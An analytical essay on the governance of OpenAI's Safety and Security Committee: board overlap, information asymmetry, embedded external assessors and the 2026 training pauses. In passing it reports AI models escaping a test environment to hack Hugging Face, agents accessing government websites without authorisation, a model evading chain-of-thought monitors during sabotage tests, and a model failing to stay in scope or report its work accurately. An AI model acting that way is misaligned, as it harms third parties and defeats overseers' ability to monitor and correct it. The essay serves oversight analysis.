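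The separation protects the SSC from the Group, whose directors have no say over it when acting in that role. If the SSC belonged to the Group's board, that board could dissolve it, replace its members or rewrite its remit, and investors would have more ways to press for such changes. The Foundation must also approve certain changes to the Group's constitution, including any that would particularly harm the Foundation's special shares. These protections last only while the Foundation keeps those shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

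The overlap between the boards weakens all of this. Apart from Kolter and Christiano, the Foundation's directors also serve on the Group's board. The Foundation's strongest power is its right to dismiss the Group's directors, but if its directors used that power, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. If the Group broke its contract with the Foundation, mostly the same people would decide for both sides whether to sue or settle.

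A board that meets in two capacities may also stop distinguishing between them. At the 2026 trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as evidence that the directors had lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role, which is somewhat unfair because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. Still, the Foundation's chair might have been expected to mention that one of its committees can halt the Group's releases.

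The overlap does have one advantage for the SSC. The Group's directors may consider only the mission in safety matters, including the SSC's decisions. Most of them will already know the committee's reasons through their roles at the Foundation, so they are less likely to dismiss its objection as interference by outsiders.

### A disagreement worked through the rules

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model with High cyber capabilities. The SAG advises a delay, Altman wants to launch, the SSC objects, and the Foundation's board is split.

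The SAG's part is fairly clear. It finds that the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough and recommends better ones. If its members disagree, the chair settles the group's position. The recommendation then goes to Altman. But the case might not reach the SAG at all, because OpenAI's latest account provides only that it "may".

Altman can then decide to launch, because the Preparedness Framework allows him to overrule the SAG and accept the remaining risk. But the framework also forbids releasing a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG has just found that the safeguards do not. He would be following the framework's procedure but arguably breaking its rule on safeguards. OpenAI would have to document why it considered the risk acceptable, and California could examine that explanation.

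It is also unclear what Altman may take into account. The rule that only the mission counts in safety matters binds the Group's directors. Altman is one of them, but he makes the launch decision as chief executive. He could claim he was free to consider revenue in that role, although that would be a strange reading of a rule meant to keep investors' interests out of safety decisions.

An objection from the SSC has no effect by itself under any of the texts, so the committee has to order a halt or require specific safeguards. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. If the committee has five members and decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need the support of at least one director who also sits on the Group's board.

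When the SSC decides could matter as much as how it votes. The published rules don't require management to delay a launch while the committee deliberates, unless its approval right covers launches. The committee could probably order OpenAI to withdraw a model that customers reach through OpenAI's servers, but an order to halt would come too late if OpenAI had already released the weights for anyone to download.

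The result of the split on the full board depends on which text governs. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board needs a majority to reverse Altman and does not have one, so the model is released. The same happens under the September 2024 wording if the committee and the board have to act together. Under the memorandum, the halt is the SSC's own decision, and a divided board lacks the votes to lift it or to change the committee's powers, so the model is not released. For the reasons given above, the memorandum should prevail.

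The SSC would still need someone to carry out its order, because the engineers who can release the model work for the Group. If Altman refused to comply, the Group's directors could instruct him to. But Kolter and Christiano do not vote on the Group's board. If the Foundation's board were evenly divided, with both of them in favour of delay, and no one else changed their view, the directors who want to launch would have a majority of two on the Group's board.

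The Foundation could respond by removing some of the Group's directors or suing to enforce the contract, but either step would normally need a majority of its board, which is split. Unless the unpublished resolution lets the SSC hire its own lawyers and sue in the Foundation's name, the SSC's remaining option would be to ask an attorney general to act. Kolter has testified that management did not push back when the committee used its authority, so the committee has apparently never needed to try any of these steps.

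## What the committee is told, and by whom

The SSC will halt a release only if its members have reason to think the model is dangerous, and they get most of their information from the people who want to release it. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that "company leadership" would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. If a briefing is false, as Altman's report of three DSB approvals apparently was, the directors may not know what to ask. Even an honest briefing gives managers a lot of influence, because they know far more about the model than part-time directors do and they decide which results to show.

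### Why information decides who decides

The best-known economic account of this problem is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). It argues that someone with the right to decide will usually follow the advice of a better-informed subordinate, so real authority depends on who has the information.

Their model has an overseer, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates the options and recommends one. One of their examples is a board of directors and its managers. For the SSC, the options might be to release a model to everyone now, to start with a few hundred vetted users, or to wait for better safeguards. At first neither side knows how each option would turn out. Some would go very badly, so neither wants to choose without more information. The agent may also prefer a different option from the overseer, for instance because it is better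 for the agent's career.

Both sides then try to find out what each option would lead to. The overseer learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The managers learn everything with probability *e* and otherwise learn nothing. There are three possible outcomes:

- The overseer is informed (probability *E*) and picks the option the overseer prefers, whatever the managers recommend.
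- Only the managers are informed (probability (1 − *E*)*e*). They recommend their own favourite and the overseer accepts it, since it is better on average than doing nothing.
- Nobody is informed (probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*)), and nothing happens.

The managers' real authority is therefore (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose they understand a new model well in nine cases out of ten, so *e* = 0.9. If the overseer has a one in ten chance of being independently informed (*E* = 0.1), the managers settle 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and the overseer settles 10%. If the overseer's chance rises to one in two (*E* = 0.5) while its legal powers stay the same, the managers settle 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and the overseer 50%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *E* or *e* at OpenAI.

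Closer oversight weakens managers' incentive to investigate in this model. Managers investigate because they hope to get the option they like, and their work is wasted if an informed overseer overrules them. They keep working until the expected gain from a little more effort, (1 − *E*)*b*, equals the added burden of that effort, where *b* is the value to them of their favourite option. A higher *E* lowers the expected gain, so *e* falls.

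The size of this loss depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. Suppose the managers' favourite option is worth, on average, 90% as much to the overseer as the overseer's own favourite. Raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 then leaves the overseer worse off if *e* drops from 0.9 to below about 0.73, even without counting the overseer's effort. If the managers' favourite is worth only half as much to the overseer, the extra oversight leaves the overseer better off unless the managers almost stop investigating. Close oversight is therefore most likely to backfire when the managers already want nearly the same thing as the overseer.

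Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases in which everyone knows in advance what bad behaviour looks like, such as embezzlement. In those cases, closer checking simply makes people behave better. Some safety review is like this. The SSC could check whether staff ran the tests that the Preparedness Framework requires, and staff would probably be more careful if they expected the check. Looking for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of takes more initiative, and a committee that second-guessed everything could discourage that initiative.

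Managers may also have a reason to withhold information. If the overseer stays uninformed, managers get their own way with probability *e*. They gain by telling the overseer more only if the overseer's choice would give them more than *e* times the benefit of their own. With *e* = 0.9, they would volunteer information only if they expected to lose less than a tenth of that benefit. Well-informed managers whose plans differ even moderately from the committee's therefore have little reason to help it understand the model.

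The SSC need not be as weak as the uninformed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's basic model. That overseer accepts advice blindly because the model assumes that the managers' favourite option is always at least as good for the overseer as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that the result changes if one option would do harm. The overseer can then refuse to approve anything until the managers produce checkable evidence that rules out the harmful option. A committee with no sources of its own could get information this way if it were willing to halt any release that management had not shown to be safe, and if management believed it would.

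### The committee's channels

In its September 2024 post, OpenAI said that besides briefings before launches, the committee would keep receiving reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on how the company monitored models after release. The committee would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams.

Those meetings could be the most useful part of the arrangement, because a director can ask the person who ran a test what worried them about the results. Their usefulness depends largely on who picks the representatives and whether their managers are in the room, and OpenAI specified neither. The meetings became more important when OpenAI rebuilt the committee without the four heads of safety and security teams, because the directors then had to learn from others what those four had known.

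The SAG could also be a good source, but it sends its recommendations to management, and the SSC can demand a report only if it knows there is something to ask for. Sending each recommendation to the SSC at the same time as to Altman would take almost no effort, and the directors would know whenever he had overruled the SAG.

OpenAI's September 2024 post did not mention the SSC having its own staff or advisers. The board's unpublished resolution from that month may allow the SSC to hire some. Without them, the SSC relies on its members' time and expertise, mainly Kolter's and Christiano's. Christiano also attends the Group's board meetings as an observer, where he can hear directors discuss a product and learn about the business without relying on an SSC briefing, though the Group's directors rely on management too.

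Employees could in principle go to the committee directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to it after OpenAI had dismissed them. This is weak evidence that current staff lack a trusted private route, since the three may have wanted publicity. A confidential route would still be worth having, because someone who fears their manager's reaction is unlikely to speak up in a meeting the manager arranged.

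Having several sources of information helps the committee only to the extent that they fail independently. If it had three independent sources, each with a 20% chance of revealing a given problem, it would learn of the problem about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If one executive decided what all three could disclose, that chance could be as low as 20%. A briefing, a written report and a meeting with chosen representatives may therefore be closer to one check on management than to three.

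### A week to test GPT-4o

Reviewers also need time. The launch of GPT-4o in spring 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, testers completed the framework's evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the episode to the newspaper, all of whom spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

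A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous but speaking for OpenAI, confirmed much of this. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and "this was just not the best way to do it". His team had prepared with dry runs and by booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the SAG that time to analyse the results would be limited.

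OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The testers could have completed every test in a week and still left the SAG too little time to think about the results. The tight schedule is well established, since OpenAI's own representative confirmed it. There is much less evidence that the schedule led OpenAI to release a dangerous model, and even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

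The preparedness team did have a sensible fallback plan. In April its representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the evaluations showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made the new version easier to reject, because OpenAI would still have a product to launch on the day. But the plan worked only if someone recognised a problem before the launch, which might take an hour if a result was obviously alarming, but might require another experiment and a second opinion if it was ambiguous.

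Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority. They observe that directors who get involved only once the annual report is in front of them usually have to approve it. Similarly, the SAG had the right to recommend against releasing GPT-4o, but the launch date limited its chance of finding a reason to do so.

OpenAI created the SSC about two weeks after the launch. Had it existed earlier, it would presumably have depended on the SAG's hurried analysis, and its directors would have had even less time to question that analysis. A rule giving reviewers, say, ten working days with the final results before any model launches would help. Managers might object that every delay gives competitors an advantage, but they could avoid most of the delay by giving reviewers the results as they come in, so that some of the ten days pass before the final results arrive.

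### The preparedness team in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team, which had tested GPT-4o two years earlier, assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

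An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin acknowledged not asking OpenAI for comment before publishing the original article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Both sides accept that OpenAI divided responsibility by subject among senior staff. OpenAI's statement adds that these staff share a boss, which partly answers the worry that nobody is looking at the risks as a whole. It is still unclear how much of the old team's shared work survived, and whether Jain reports to someone who is also responsible for finishing models.

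There is a good argument for putting safety work under research leaders. Safety staff who assess a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except approve it or object. If they work with the researchers during training, they can spot problems while they are easy to fix, influence how the next model is built, and understand the results better. In 2024 OpenAI had already reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to create what it called "tighter connections across the company".

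The argument against this is that assessors may become less independent. A research leader wants the model to succeed, and may also control an assessor's budget and promotion. NASA's shuttle engineers similarly depended on the programme they were checking. Even an honest assessor may judge a model too generously after helping to build it, as managers may when they waive a review in good faith.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, integration probably raises *e*, because managers learn more about the model, but it may lower *E* if the SSC loses a separate team that could give it a different view. OpenAI could get most of the benefit at lower risk by keeping specialists inside research teams while a small separate group writes the final assessment. That group would need its own budget and direct access to the SSC.

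Dividing the work by subject also causes a problem when a risk spans more than one subject. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. Someone looking only at hacking skill could miss how likely a model was to escape, and someone looking only at its behaviour in tests could miss how much damage it could do. The SSC needs someone to combine these assessments. If that person is always Jain, the committee gets a coherent briefing but has no second account to compare it with.

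### The embedded assessors

The assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could give the committee such an account. OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed that September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already argued that outside assessments "protect against blind spots".

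Outside testers had mostly worked through the same kind of interface customers use. The embedded assessors can work inside OpenAI and see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro quoted the company. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The four organisations have different jobs.

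| Assessor | What it assesses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Covers agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that researchers can fix problems | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |
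| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Covers one training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

Apollo's assessment is the most developed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will test whether training rewards subversion, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property,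 but it agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November terms give them much less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the group's access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

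OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI deserves some credit for starting without agreed standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took a similar view, praising the choice of assessors but insisting that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Outside investigators are also limited by time. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in the summer. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is a hostile source,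 since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the problem. Four months for a team of six is a big improvement.

The restrictions on talking to staff could matter more than those on data. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to NPR, OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an assessor has to know whom to ask for, and an employee with awkward information may not want management to know that they approached the assessors.

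Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, which is reasonable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. That warns readers that something is missing, though they may not be able to tell whether it is important.

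### Whether the findings reach the committee directly

Transluce has the clearest published route to the SSC. The committee is to receive the "complete, unredacted version" of Transluce's findings, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI and can then take it to executives and the SSC. If that is not enough, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

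Transluce can therefore reach the directors even against the wishes of OpenAI's management. This is the best evidence of a channel to the SSC that management does not control. The findings themselves are less certain to bypass management, because the terms do not specify whether Transluce or OpenAI will give the committee the full version of the report, and OpenAI has the right to see the report before publication. The simplest arrangement would be for Transluce to send the full version to the committee and OpenAI at the same time.

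The committee's copy will be especially important for models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but is not allowed to publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from that part of the work, though the SSC should see it. If the results are bad, the directors may be the only people outside management who can act on them.

OpenAI's protocols on "oversight and dispute resolution" cover the whole programme, so the other assessors may have the same right to approach the committee. Goodfire's findings seem the least likely to reach the committee, because it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's role to contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests it values its independence.

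A direct route to the SSC does not stop management from giving it an accurate but incomplete picture by deciding what Transluce may look at. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, chooses the evaluations they may review and rules on their requests for more. Transluce will partly remedy this by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It is also taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace.

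The pilots look modest compared with what independent researchers have recommended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce has a way to escalate concerns, but its pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

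Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. How much weight Transluce's findings carry will depend partly on timing. Transluce starts in early December 2026 and will finish in January at the earliest, and its published terms do not require OpenAI to hold back any model until then. The SSC could itself ask for interim findings and block the release of any model under assessment until it has read them.

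## Whether the committee has ever stopped anything

The public does not know whether the SSC has ever halted or delayed a release, because its chair, Zico Kolter, has declined to say. OpenAI stopped several things in 2026, including the release of a new model, but its announcements did not credit the committee with any of those decisions.

### The committee's record since September 2024

The review of o1 is the committee's best-documented act. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the full board also reviewed the model's safety assessment. OpenAI did not publish what either body concluded, whether it asked for changes, or how long before the launch it saw the results. The announcement is equally consistent with instant approval and with a review that forced a month of extra tests. Altman also appears to have been on the committee at the time, so the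 case is little evidence about the group that replaced it.

The o1 launch seems to be the only one for which OpenAI has described what the committee looked at. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI stated that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases" and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved. OpenAI omitted its earlier phrase "along with the full board" and gave no example of a release that the committee had reviewed or delayed.

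In an Associated Press interview a few days after OpenAI made its agreements with California and Delaware, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said the committee has "the ability to do things like request delays of model releases" until the company has put certain safeguards in place, and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

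His refusal is not evidence either way, because he would have had a reason to spare the company embarrassment if the committee had stopped a launch, and a reason to keep his committee from looking idle if it never had.

Kolter's word "request" is a little more informative. A request that managers can refuse is only advice, which is weaker than the power to halt that the agreements describe. But people who can give orders often ask first, and Kolter may have been polite about his colleagues.

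Kolter testified that management did not push back when the committee used its authority. Taken literally, this implies that the committee has used it at least once, though it might have delayed a launch or only asked for another test. Managers may have accepted its decisions because they respected its judgement or because its requests were minor. The testimony is still the best evidence that the committee has done more than listen to briefings.

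In September 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) described the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched the week before. This Ukrainian report draws on the technology site TechCrunch. If its description is right, the committee must at least have allowed Astra's release. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety after them.

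Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments to the two states could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be "words on paper". He did not think anyone knew yet which it was. OpenAI had several opportunities in 2026 to show whether the directors took the commitments seriously.

### The August pause in training

In response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack.

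Altman himself announced the pause, writing "We have paused some frontier RL training," according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He added that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a fuller account, which also uses "we" and does not mention the SSC. The pause came after the harm to Hugging Face, though it may have prevented further harm.

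It would be unfair to fault the committee for its absence from this announcement. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in the same post, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Part-time directors could not meet that quickly, and engineers should not have to wait for them.

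The decision to restart is a better test of the committee's authority, because the emergency had passed and OpenAI had several weeks to consult the committee. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before continuing with the large training run. OpenAI resumed the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It did not say whether the committee had approved those requirements or seen the evidence.

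### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra during the same weeks, for a different reason. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

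Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the pause one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. So OpenAI's own rules were at least part of the reason for the delay, and those rules apply whether or not a director objects.

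OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. At first the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so these restrictions came before any known harm from the model.

An independent opinion would have been especially valuable here because the evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra did not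 try in any.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Someone had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring it.

OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, a judgement that the Preparedness Framework leaves to management. The SSC may have asked for the limits on cyber features as a condition of release, or managers may have come up with them on their own. OpenAI did not say whose idea they were, and it did not mention the committee in its 1 September post or the launch overview.

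### The September pause and the shelved model

Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that before the pause OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the information they accessed was already public. This pause followed actual misbehaviour, but neither report describes any damage.

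OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The strength of that promise depends heavily on who "we" refers to. The directors control the restart if it means the SSC, but management decides for itself if it means Altman and his safety staff. Neither report mentions the SSC.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a veto. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model for the time being, and in November it confirmed that the model was still on hold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

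This stop came before the public could use the model. Beaumont traced it to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised, and Jain explained it to the press. No one in either report, including Jain, attributed the decision to the SSC.

| Stop | Who announced or explained it | SSC credited? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, August | Altman and OpenAI | No | After the attack on Hugging Face |
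| Limits on GPT-6 Astra, August and September | OpenAI | No | Before any known harm from the model |
| Training pause, September | OpenAI | No | After agents accessed government websites |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Jain | No | Before public release |

Together the four stops are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's managers were willing to be cautious. OpenAI wrote that the August measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But managers also had outside reasons for caution, since the company announced the shelving the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

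These decisions are weak evidence of the SSC's authority, because managers seem to have wanted to stop in each case. Stronger evidence would be a case in which managers wanted to go ahead and the committee prevented them. The committee may have pressed for some of these decisions in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### How little a lack of vetoes proves

A committee with no known veto in two years is not necessarily powerless, as a rough calculation shows.

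Assume that 5% of the releases that come to the committee deserve a stop, that a good committee catches every one of them, and that it has carried out 20 reviews. All three figures are assumptions, chosen for illustration. If the reviews are independent of each other, the chance that a good committee stops nothing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. A committee that never stops anything will have the same clean record 100% of the time. The record therefore favours the powerless committee by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the committee is powerless at about 74%. That is a real change of opinion, but it leaves roughly one chance in four that the committee is excellent.

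The result depends heavily on the 5%. If only 1% of releases deserve a stop, a good committee has an 82% chance of stopping nothing in 20 reviews, and the factor falls to 1.2, which is hardly evidence. If 10% deserve one, the chance is 12% and the factor rises to 8.2. So people who think OpenAI's launches are often reckless should be much more suspicious of a clean record than people who think they are mostly fine, even if both groups agree on every fact about the committee.

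A partly effective committee is even harder to distinguish from a powerless one. If it catches half of the releases that should be stopped, again assuming 5% should be, it has a 60% chance of stopping nothing in 20 reviews. A powerless committee would be only 1.7 times as likely to produce that record.

These figures also depend on outsiders knowing that the committee has never stopped anything. Outsiders know only that they haven't heard of a veto, which is weaker evidence the more confidential the committee's work is. If they would learn of 30% of the stops that a good committee made, the chance of hearing of none in 20 reviews is about 74%, and the factor drops from 2.8 to 1.4.

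OpenAI has given a similar warning about its own tests. On 9 September, six days after launching Astra, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's risks and test results, to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a committee with no observed vetoes.

A single case in which the SSC approved a model despite knowing it had a serious problem would be more informative than a lack of vetoes, because outsiders would not have to guess how many releases deserved to be stopped. For the same reason, the DSB's reported failure to act on the Indian test counts more against that board than a lack of vetoes counts against the SSC.

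### Proposals that managers withdraw

A powerful committee might also issue few vetoes because managers don't bring it proposals they expect it to refuse. Suppose OpenAI's teams draw up 100 launch plans, five of which are bad enough to stop, and managers withdraw four of those five before review. The committee then reviews 96 plans, only one of which it should stop. There is about an 80% chance that its first 20 reviews will include no veto, even though the expectation of a refusal has prevented four bad launches.

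The reviewers' file would look much the same whether managers fixed or dropped awkward products because they feared the committee, or used waivers to launch them without review. What happened to the products afterwards would distinguish the two cases.

Kolter can influence plans early. O'Brien reported that the agreement with California gives him "full observation rights" at the Group's board meetings and access to the information its directors receive about safety decisions. He could object to a plan at one of those meetings months before the SSC reviewed it, and managers might change the plan without anyone recording a refusal.

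The committee may have influenced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on who set the launch criteria that the model failed to meet. If Jain's team applied criteria that the committee had approved, as OpenAI had promised in 2024, the directors deserve some of the credit even if none of them discussed the model. They deserve none if managers wrote the criteria without the committee. OpenAI has not made clear which of these happened.

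This reading can explain almost any outcome, because its defenders can treat a veto as a sign of strength and the lack of one as a sign of deterrence. To support it, they need evidence that could have contradicted it, and four kinds of record would provide that.

| Record | If managers take the committee seriously | If the committee has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The committee sets specific requirements and managers meet them before launch | It sets none, or only ones that managers had already planned |
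| Delays | Launch dates move after the committee asks questions | Dates move only for managers' own reasons |
| Resubmissions | Managers withdraw some proposals and return with stronger safeguards | Proposals pass unchanged at the first attempt |
| Dissents | Members sometimes vote against a release, and changes follow | Nobody votes against, or such votes change nothing |

The records would have to include dates. A condition would be good evidence of the committee's influence if the committee set it a month before managers announced the same safeguard, but no evidence if the committee set it afterward. The committee would also need to log informal objections, since a manager might drop a plan after a phone call from Kolter, leaving no resubmission to count.

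A log of conditions would probably be the most useful of the four. Even managers who try hard to please the committee cannot predict its views perfectly, so it should occasionally want something changed. If it had set no conditions in 20 reviews, the deterrence reading would be much harder to believe.

If managers adapt their plans to the committee, they should become more cautious when a stricter member joins. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, and within three weeks OpenAI had paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing is suggestive at most. OpenAI's agents had also accessed government websites without permission, which would worry managers whoever sat on the committee, and OpenAI had imposed the August pause before Christiano arrived.

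### What OpenAI publishes, and the case for secrecy

OpenAI publishes a great deal about the models themselves. Its safety publications page, *Safety*, lists system cards, addenda for later models, and posts on how the company detects misbehaviour. The Astra system card has a public log of corrections, in which OpenAI noted on 22 September that it had revised some health test results because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI has also published procedures for reporting safety incidents.

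OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable record of conditions, resubmissions or dissents from the SSC. It disclosed delays in 2026 but presented them as company decisions. In late October it issued a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model in the same series as GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC reviewed Terra or asked for any changes because of the problems with Astra.

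There are good reasons to keep the committee's discussions private. Staff may be less frank about a model's weaknesses if they expect their comments to become public. Publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers exploit it before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over the safety of its products, and a director who expects a plaintiff to quote a written dissent may not write one.

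Secrecy might even give the committee more influence, because managers can accept a request for more testing without appearing to have lost an argument. If the committee announced every objection, managers might fight harder to avoid one.

These arguments are strong against publishing minutes but much weaker against publishing numbers. The committee could report once a year how many releases it had reviewed, approved with conditions and delayed. That would not expose any security flaws or employees' private remarks. If there were so few reviews that journalists could guess which model was meant, the committee could wait a year before publishing. Kolter could also have told O'Brien that the committee had required changes at least once, if that was true, without identifying the model.

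OpenAI has not treated the committee's work as completely secret, either. Having disclosed the o1 review, it could have disclosed the outcome.

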